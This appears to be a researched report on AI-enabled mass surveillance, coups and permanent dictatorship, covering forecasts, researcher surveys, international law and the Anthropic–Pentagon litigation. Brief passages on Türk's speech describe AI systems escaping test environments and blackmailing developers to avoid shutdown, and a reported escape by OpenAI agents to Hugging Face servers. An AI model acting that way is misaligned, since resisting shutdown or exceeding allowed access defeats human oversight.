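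Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, guessed in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025) that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. He put the risk of a coup without AI at about 2%. A coup need not lead to totalitarian rule, and most regimes that begin with one eventually fall. But if even one in ten of these AI-enabled coups produced a permanent regime, the risk from the United States alone would be about 1%, roughly three times 80,000 Hours' figure for the whole world.

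In Metaculus' *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government*, 24 forecasters had given the party a 25% chance by October 2024 of staying in power until 2100. That corresponds to an annual collapse rate of about 1.8%, which is close to the historical rate for monarchies and far too high for the party to last 1,000 years. The forecast therefore gives more support to the worry that an autocracy could still be in power when AGI arrives than to the worry that it could last forever.

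Other writers give larger numbers for broader outcomes. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If humanity survives them, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. That 30% includes a regime with abhorrent values, partly misaligned AI, nuclear war and an engineered disease, and he does not divide it between them. Forethought expects about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, measured as variance, to be resolved this century. That includes good outcomes becoming permanent as well as bad ones.

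### What AI researchers worry about

Surveys cover far more people than these forecasts but ask vaguer questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The researchers offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted. To limit bias, the researchers' invitations described the subject only vaguely, though people worried about AI may still have been more likely to finish the survey.

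"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", a survey of AI researchers, asked 1,345 of its participants how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations", 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same share did so for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% did for AI worsening economic inequality. Only the spread of false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) had higher shares.

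This shows that concern about AI-assisted repression is common among AI researchers, but not that 73% of them think permanent tyranny is likely. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and their results cannot separate these reasons. A researcher thinking of existing repression in China and another thinking of a 1% chance of a world dictatorship could both answer "extreme". The question also doesn't specify how long the rulers would stay in power.

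Participants in the same survey also estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16%. These figures do not measure the risk of surveillance-enabled dictatorship either, because participants may not have counted rule by a few humans as disempowerment of the species.

Even if the survey had asked for the probability of a permanent dictatorship, the wording could have changed the answers greatly. Grace and colleagues found that participants expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but not to be able to take over every occupation until 2116. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included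 the odds of other rare events as examples. Small probabilities like 0.3% are probably especially sensitive to such changes in wording.

In its 2026 survey *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 experts how AI will change the international order by 2035. CFR reports that their top concerns included democratic backsliding, job losses, and AI companies gaining power over their regulators. Three-quarters expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states. These experts may therefore worry as much about companies escaping government control as about governments using AI to control people.

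### How small a probability is enough

A 0.3% risk is about 30 times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from all natural disasters in a century. If the regime ruled the whole world, a 0.3% chance of eight billion people living under it would amount to an expected 24 million people. That would justify considerable effort to prevent it, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

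If future generations are counted, almost any probability of a world dictatorship can seem important, provided the regime is assumed to last long enough. An ordinary dictatorship that rules 100 million people for 14 years produces 1.4 billion person-years of dictatorship. A world regime that rules eight billion people for 1,000 years would produce the same number in expectation if its probability were about 1 in 5,700. If it lasted a million years, a probability of about 1 in 5.7 million would be enough.

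In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the rights group AlgorithmWatch criticises this way of thinking for relying on utilitarian calculation and on a narrow view of human reason borrowed from decision theory and economics. It describes longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, so that changing the probability of extinction counts for more than building a hospital today. The criticism is strongest where the calculation assumes a reign of a million years, because that assumption has the largest effect on the result and the least evidence behind it. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this century may be the most important in history, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* that his main account of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". The criticism is much weaker against the comparison with 25 million people now alive.

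On Econlib, Caplan values a life at $10 million and calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of death for seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, so a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk would be worth $70,000. He adds that no sensible person loses sleep over a risk that small. But his own estimate for totalitarianism, 5% over 1,000 years, is much larger. If that risk is spread evenly, someone who lives to 80 has about a 0.4% chance of seeing such a government emerge, or 4,000 in a million. His calm makes more sense if he expects most of the danger to come centuries from now.

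The calculation also depends on how bad life under the regime would be. Alexander thinks things would probably go fine even after most successful coups, because a completely secure dictator in a rich world would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. Forethought argues that people who seize power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. The history of totalitarian rule supports Forethought's view, though none of those rulers was completely secure.

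A problem's priority depends on more than its probability and severity. 80,000 Hours ranks stable totalitarianism somewhat below its top priorities, but it gives its highest rating to extreme power concentration, a closely related and broader problem, without estimating an overall probability. It also considers how many people already work on a problem, which is hard to count for stable totalitarianism. It estimates that research institutes spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on protecting democratic institutions, but NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and some of that also helps to deter totalitarian states.

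The value of a surveillance ban depends on how much of the risk it would remove, and none of these estimates isolates the part due to surveillance. Suppose a ban lowered the chance of success in 80,000 Hours' calculation from 5% to 4%. The overall risk would fall by about 1 in 1,600, equivalent on average to sparing five million people now alive, which is a large benefit for one law. But if the ban also made it harder to stop an engineered pandemic, and so raised the risk of an equally bad catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,600, by the same reasoning it would do more harm than good.

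## Laws, declarations and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A ban on AI mass surveillance can make permanent dictatorship less likely only if it binds the governments that might establish one. Four international texts already restrict such surveillance or ask governments to do so. UNESCO, a UN agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was released in September 2025.

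| Text | What it prohibits | Reason given | Who escapes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO recommendation | Using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | Human rights | Nobody by name, but compliance is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Particular techniques, including most live facial recognition by police | Fundamental rights and EU values | Military, defence and national-security users; police in listed situations |
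| Council of Europe convention | No specific use, but members must consider bans | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defence; national security, if a member chooses |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Nothing itself; it asks governments to agree on prohibitions | Both rights and catastrophe | Left to governments |

### The wording on surveillance

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) contains the broadest prohibition, but also the one with the least legal force. It covers mass surveillance in one sentence, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It makes no exception for police, soldiers or spies, but it doesn't define mass surveillance either, so a government can endorse the sentence and call its own system crime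 prevention. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) notes that UNESCO's 193 members include countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

UNESCO based the prohibition on human rights. Gabriela Ramos, its spokeswoman for the text, said these technologies are invasive and infringe on rights and fundamental freedoms, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The sentence just before the prohibition requires a human to make the final decision when the effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse. This is close to the idea of lock-in, but it concerns individual decisions, such as those about life and death, not the permanence of a regime.

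The AI Act is binding, but it does not prohibit mass surveillance as such. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* summarises the prohibited techniques, which include scoring people on their behaviour, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and indiscriminately collecting images to build facial-recognition databases. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, some biometric profiling, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. A ban on AI-generated child abuse material and on sexual images made without consent takes effect in December 2026.

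Several of these bans are limited. The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Where national law allows it, police may use live facial recognition to find missing people and victims of abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate people suspected of serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. They may also use it on recorded footage, under looser conditions.

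The Act also has few rules on the surveillance that language models make possible. Its ban on biometric profiling covers using AI to infer a person's political opinions from their face, but not from their messages. If a police force had a language model rate citizens' loyalty, the ban on social scoring might apply, but only if the ratings led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. Such a system could still be illegal under other EU laws that protect personal data.

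The Act justifies these bans on the grounds of fundamental rights, human dignity and democracy. It deals with catastrophe in a separate set of rules, which require developers of the most capable AI models to assess "systemic risks". The EU's 2025 code of practice for those developers names four such risks, none of which is surveillance: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

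The Council of Europe convention requires each member to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a member could conclude that none do. The convention's preamble opposes using AI for repression, including through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, but the convention contains no list of prohibited uses.

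The Global Call is the only one of the four to give both kinds of reason, warning of engineered pandemics and mass unemployment as well as systematic human-rights violations. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but doesn't specify them. Its organisers offer examples, including a ban on mass surveillance, for which they cite the UNESCO text. However, the Call does not argue that surveillance could itself lead to catastrophe.

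### Exemptions for security agencies

Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the AI Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A shop that used AI to read its employees' emotions could therefore break the Act, but an intelligence agency that ran the same software on an entire city solely for national security would not.

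This is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent lock-in, because a ruler who wants to stay in power indefinitely will rely on the security services. East Germany's Stasi was officially a ministry for state security, and Chinese officials justify the police platform in Xinjiang on security grounds. An exemption based on the purpose of a system is easy to abuse when the government decides what threatens national security.

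The Council of Europe convention handles this a little better. It excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. A government that used its intelligence service to disable the opposition would violate that condition, though the convention has no court of its own to rule on the violation.

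These exemptions exist because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and because few governments would sign a text that stopped them from looking for foreign spies. The agencies are still subject to national constitutions and to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Those protections may be enough in a country with independent courts, but the lock-in argument is about governments that have weakened their courts or are trying to.

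An exemption could apply to investigations of particular suspects rather than to whole agencies, though none of the four texts includes such an exemption. It would let an intelligence service use AI to follow a suspected spy and the people the suspect meets, but not to analyse everyone's messages in the hope of finding a spy.

### Türk's speech to the Human Rights Council

On 7 September 2026 the UN's human-rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He called for "cast iron guarantees" of AI safety and said he would write to AI companies (Türk, 2026, *HRC 63*). He also wanted the countries that host AI or supply its parts to agree on red lines, with independent verification. The Global Call's deadline for such an agreement was less than four months away.

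The danger he described was AI that escapes human control, such as systems that break out of their testing environments or blackmail developers to avoid being switched off. Katanich thinks he was referring partly to an incident disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and gained access to servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software.

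Türk discussed surveillance later, in a passage on protest and free expression. He said it was an increasingly powerful tool of repression in several countries, and named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. He did not call it an existential risk or ask for a red line against it. When he raised Xinjiang, he spoke of detention, counter-terrorism laws and torture, but did not mention the surveillance platform.

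He came closest to the lock-in argument when he complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI. But he meant the owners of technology companies, and he accused them of exploiting people's data, not of planning to rule. He said that AI affects the fundamental principles of democracy but didn't explain how. The speech shows that a leading human-rights official can accept the language of existential risk without applying it to surveillance.

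### Amodei's proposed prohibition

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He thinks domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda clearly fail this test, and calls both entirely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw a line on autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, because democracies may need them to defend themselves.

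The prohibition, which uses law to restrain democracies, is the third of five defences Amodei recommends. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, and the second is to give democracies' armies and intelligence services powerful AI. The international taboo comes fourth, and scrutiny of AI companies fifth. The order matters because a dictator could ignore a taboo. To restrain dictators, Amodei relies on superior power, and he expects that a coalition of democracies with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

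Giving democratic governments enough AI to contain China also gives them the means to repress their own people. He partly acknowledges this difficulty, comparing democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body. The legal limit at home would have to restrain a government that had just acquired the world's most powerful AI.

His suggestion that some large-scale surveillance should count as a crime against humanity would require a change in the law. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty defines such crimes as acts like murder, torture or persecution, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Surveillance that singled out an ethnic group might count as part of persecution, but equal surveillance of everybody would be harder to fit within the definition. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court. A ruler who had become impossible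 to remove would never stand trial, so the threat of prosecution could deter only people who thought they might fail, or officials who might travel abroad.

Amodei's company was already arguing with the US government about the first part of this plan when he published it.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Under those terms, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

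In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI services contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree.

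Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

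In the statement, he objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI is not reliable enough, and he offered to help improve it. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values, and better technology would not change that. Anthropic had also raised a practical problem in private emails, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

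Amodei also explained why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He wrote that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. If mass surveillance were already illegal, "all lawful uses" would exclude it and the company's restriction would be redundant. The restriction matters where the law permits something that most people would call mass surveillance, or where the government interprets the law in its own favour. Relying on the law also leaves a risk of lock-in, because a government that is turning authoritarian can change the law.

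The public refusal cited liberty and democracy rather than the risk of permanent rule. But the January essay, which warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", became part of the record the government compiled to justify its actions.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that Anthropic should not decide how the military operates. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a post in which Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

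Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made a more specific case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

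The principle is persuasive because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and a commander cannot call a supplier for permission during a battle. Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and his essay names AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed a brief for the Pentagon. In a later statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

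The specific case is weaker. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question. If the Pentagon did not want Anthropic's terms, it could buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to make that switch easier.

### What rival companies accepted

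Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order applied to every AI contract, so competitors faced the same demand. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

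Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his verdict is not neutral. Anthropic's safeguard was not much stronger. The court found that Anthropic's restrictions for the department were purely contractual. The company had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If officials had secretly broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

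Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists many other supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

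The Pentagon had invoked two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label under one of them, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other. It weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. The two courts then reached opposite final decisions.

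| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of a supply-chain risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Did Anthropic fit it? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
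| Result | Label and both orders struck down | Other label stands |

Lin relied heavily on timing. Anthropic's restrictions had existed for two years, but no one at the Pentagon called them a security risk until the dispute became public. The punishment came a day after Amodei's statement, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She also noted that the government was still discussing how to use a newer Anthropic model in sensitive work.

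The appeals court was more willing to defer. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the label reasonable and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic's inability to access a deployed model did not settle the matter, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one's behaviour in training.

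Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same law as covering deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning bears on whether companies can act as a check on surveillance. If a supplier's motives do not matter, training a model to refuse mass surveillance could look like manipulating the product so that it fails. Besides losing the contract, as it would in any market, a company that refused could lose customers who do business with the military. The majority's ruling allows the Pentagon to treat refusals this way but does not require it to.

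Neither ruling decided whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a mass scale. Lin's account of the facts does not describe any plan to do so. She ruled on retaliation, fair procedure and the limits of one procurement law. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the ruling also left open whether a company's choices about how others use its technology are themselves protected speech. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore not have prohibited mass surveillance, and the government could have gone to another supplier.

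### Why "domestic" matters

The mass surveillance restriction in Anthropic's Pentagon contract protected only Americans, and Amodei's statement expressly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. If privacy is a human right, an American company has no obvious reason to protect it only for Americans.

The lock-in argument gives a better reason to distinguish domestic from foreign surveillance. A government stays in power by controlling the people who could remove it, and those people mostly live inside its borders. Reading foreign generals' emails does little to entrench a president at home. It might help defeat a foreign dictatorship, which is why Amodei wants democracies to have such tools.

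The distinction has weak points, however. An AI system that can sort through a foreign population's messages can do the same to a government's own citizens with little modification, so a government allowed to build one for use abroad would also have a tool for repression at home. Allied governments could watch each other's citizens and exchange the results. And if Amodei is right that a country might take over others through surveillance and propaganda, watching foreigners could also contribute to permanent rule.

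"Domestic" and "of Americans" also mean different things. A rule against mass surveillance of Americans may leave out many immigrants living in the United States, while a rule against domestic surveillance covers them but may leave out Americans abroad. Governments often test harsh surveillance on people with few political rights, as China has done in Xinjiang. A ban meant to prevent lock-in should therefore protect everyone in the country, whatever their citizenship.

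### After the September ruling

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

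Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest within weeks. In June, a presidential memo also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI model that the armed forces depend on without the government's prior approval. If a supplier discovered that the government was using such a model to watch the whole population, it would need the government's permission to change the model to stop the surveillance.

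The dispute would have gone differently in Europe, but probably no better for opponents of surveillance. Constantin observes that a European AI company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, because the AI Act does not apply to military uses. In both Europe and the United States, a company's refusal would matter most when security agencies use AI, because the new AI rules restrict that use least. Amodei favors legislation, and events in the months after his essay support that position. The Pentagon needed less than a year to replace a supplier that refused, but a statute would also have applied to the replacement.

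## Whether the catastrophic-risk framing unites the rights and safety camps

A law against AI mass surveillance needs a majority, and the rights camp and the safety camp could assemble one more easily together than apart. Both dislike the idea of a government that watches everyone. But people who support the same slogan may still vote differently on the clauses of a law. Three questions test how far the camps agree:

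- Would both ban the same acts?
- Would both refuse the same exceptions, for example for the police or the intelligence services?
- Would both keep the ban when it got in the way of something else they wanted, such as stopping a pandemic?

The table answers these questions for six cases. The answers are inferences from arguments published by members of each camp, and individuals in both camps would dispute some of these inferences.

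| Case | Same acts? | Same exceptions? | Ban kept in a conflict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face recognition at one stadium | No, mainly the rights camp objects | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| A state system that reads all messages | Yes | Mostly | The safety camp is divided |
| Biased welfare-fraud scoring | No, mainly the rights camp objects | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Bulk interception of foreigners | No, Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence | No | No |
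| Monitoring of AI data centres | Yes, neither has much reason to ban it | Not if inspectors read users' prompts | Doubtful |
| Exports of surveillance tools | Largely, for sales to dictatorships | Probably not for sales to allies | Doubtful |

### Where each camp would draw the line

The camps come closest to agreeing in their opposition to a state system that reads everyone's messages. The rights camp objects that it invades the privacy of people who are not suspects and discourages them from speaking freely. The safety camp worries that a government could use it to identify opponents before they organise. Both camps could accept the police reading a particular suspect's messages with a warrant.

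The rights and safety camps might still disagree about mass surveillance that seemed likely to prevent a disaster. Bostrom makes a conditional case for watching everyone, and Scher lists scanning all AI prompts as one way to find banned research, but Amodei would prohibit domestic mass surveillance whatever its benefits. The rights camp has no unconditional rule either, at least in European law, because the European Convention on Human Rights lets governments interfere with private life where necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect national security. A campaigner who relies on the Convention therefore has to argue that mass surveillance is unnecessary or disproportionate. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship has a reason to reject that test altogether, so the safety camp's argument could lead to a stricter ban.

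Face recognition at a single stadium divides the rights and safety camps. If 60,000 people attend a match and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, stewards would stop 60 innocent people. The bans on facial recognition that Schneier and Penney want could prevent this, but using the technology at one stadium would not make a government permanent.

The safety camp would have more reason to object if the stadium shared its images with the police. Moscow's police used the metro's fare-payment system to detain protesters, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, had partnered with more than 2,000 US police departments. Both camps could support a rule against connecting private cameras to police databases, though many in the rights camp would also want the face recognition removed.

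Welfare-fraud scoring also concerns mainly the rights camp. Amsterdam's system was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens, which is discrimination whether or not the system could help a dictator. It covered only people who applied for welfare, so it may not count as mass surveillance. The camps could even disagree about whether to fix such a system. Removing the bias and making the scores more accurate would address part of the rights camp's objection, but a government that could score people accurately would have a better tool for repression.

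On bulk interception, the rights camp would protect foreigners as well as citizens, but the lock-in argument leaves room for spying abroad.

The safety camp itself wants monitoring of AI data centres. The rights camp has little reason to object if inspectors only count chips. If inspectors asked to read what people type into AI models, the rights camp would probably oppose this, while some in the safety camp would call it a necessary exception.

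Both camps have reasons to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to dictatorships. The rights camp wants to protect the people the buyer would soon be watching. The safety camp should worry most about buyers that could lead in AGI, and few importers of these tools could. The camps may also disagree about allies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland. Both countries belong to NATO. Someone who wants democracies to stand together against China might exempt such allies from an export ban, but a rights campaigner would have no reason to.

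### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reasons

Agreement on one or two cases may be enough to pass a law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that people who worry about near-term harms from AI and those who worry about long-term harms use the "incompletely theorised agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people who disagree about principles agree on a particular rule and leave their reasons unsettled. Stix and Maas recommend this when a problem is urgent and the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

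One of their examples comes close to a surveillance ban. They suggest joint support for rules that restrict tools that let authorities shape people's behaviour and values, promote AI that preserves privacy, and hold whoever runs these tools accountable. People could support such rules for different reasons without having to convince each other. One person might support them because companies profit from personal data, and another because a generation with such tools might lock in its values forever.

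Stix and Maas also argue from history that experts have more influence when they cooperate. In 2003 a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley helped reduce the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete policy goals and built links with officials and with Soviet colleagues. Their work prepared the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. A few chosen examples cannot show that unity brings success, because a cause that is easy to win may also be easy to unite around. But the missile scientists did have a precisely defined thing to restrict, which opponents of surveillance often lack.

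Stix and Maas acknowledge that, under their proposal, the parties may not discover the limits of their agreement until a new case breaks it. An early deal may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst result would be agreement on a vague principle, because the parties would stop debating their differences without gaining a usable law. UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance is vague in this way because it does not define the term.

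A ban on analysing a whole population's data without individual suspicion is specific enough to vote on. But if it did not mention prompts to AI models, rights campaigners would assume that it protected prompts, while some AI-safety researchers would assume that inspectors could still scan them for banned research. The coalition could break up over the first court case. The camps would therefore have to write the exceptions into the law, though they could leave out their reasons for supporting it.

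### Present harms as steps towards catastrophe

The rights and safety camps would have more reason to unite if the harms that the rights camp fights now could cause the catastrophe that the safety camp fears. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how this could happen without assuming AGI. Citing Feldstein, they note that even democracies with a strong rule of law often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. They ask how these countries will cope with more powerful technology if they cannot meet their own standards now. On this view, enforcing privacy law today also helps countries prepare for more dangerous technology.

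Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and disinformation deepens the divisions between them. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

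Surveillance contributes to the collapse by making people censor themselves and lose trust in institutions. Kasirzadeh also describes a loop in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. In this account, the loss of privacy and trust helps cause the catastrophe, so the rights camp would not have to present it as only a warning sign.

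However, the surveillance society in this story collapses, whereas the lock-in argument is about a regime that never does, so evidence for one outcome doesn't necessarily support the other. For instance, the loss of trust that Stasi informers caused supports Kasirzadeh's theory but not the lock-in argument. The two dangers can coexist, because a regime can survive events that devastate its people. North Korea's government stayed in power through a 1990s famine that killed hundreds of thousands. A joint campaign could therefore warn of both dangers, but it would need separate evidence for each.

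Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

One objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should look for early warning signs and simulate how harms combine. Until they succeed, nobody can say how much closer any particular surveillance system brings society to collapse. Kasirzadeh also accepts that some social harms have no existential implications, so surveillance at the stadium and the welfare office might still concern only the rights camp.

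### What the rights camp could lose

When police in Xinjiang detain a Uyghur for ordinary religious behaviour, they wrong that person even if the Chinese government falls next year. In an argument about permanent dictatorship, the same detention matters mainly as evidence of what a future regime might do. The rights camp therefore wants the detainee released and compensated, the data deleted and the officials punished, while a law that aimed only to prevent lock-in could omit most of these remedies.

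The threshold for action would also rise. The rights camp considers a single unjustified violation reason enough to act, but under the lock-in argument, the case for acting depends on how much a system adds to a global risk. In the earlier example, a ban reduced that risk by about 1 in 1,600, equivalent to sparing five million people. If 100,000 surveillance systems contributed equally to the risk, banning one would be equivalent to sparing 50 people. That would still be worth doing, but people who think this way would usually find better uses for their time. A stadium's cameras would contribute much less than a national police database.

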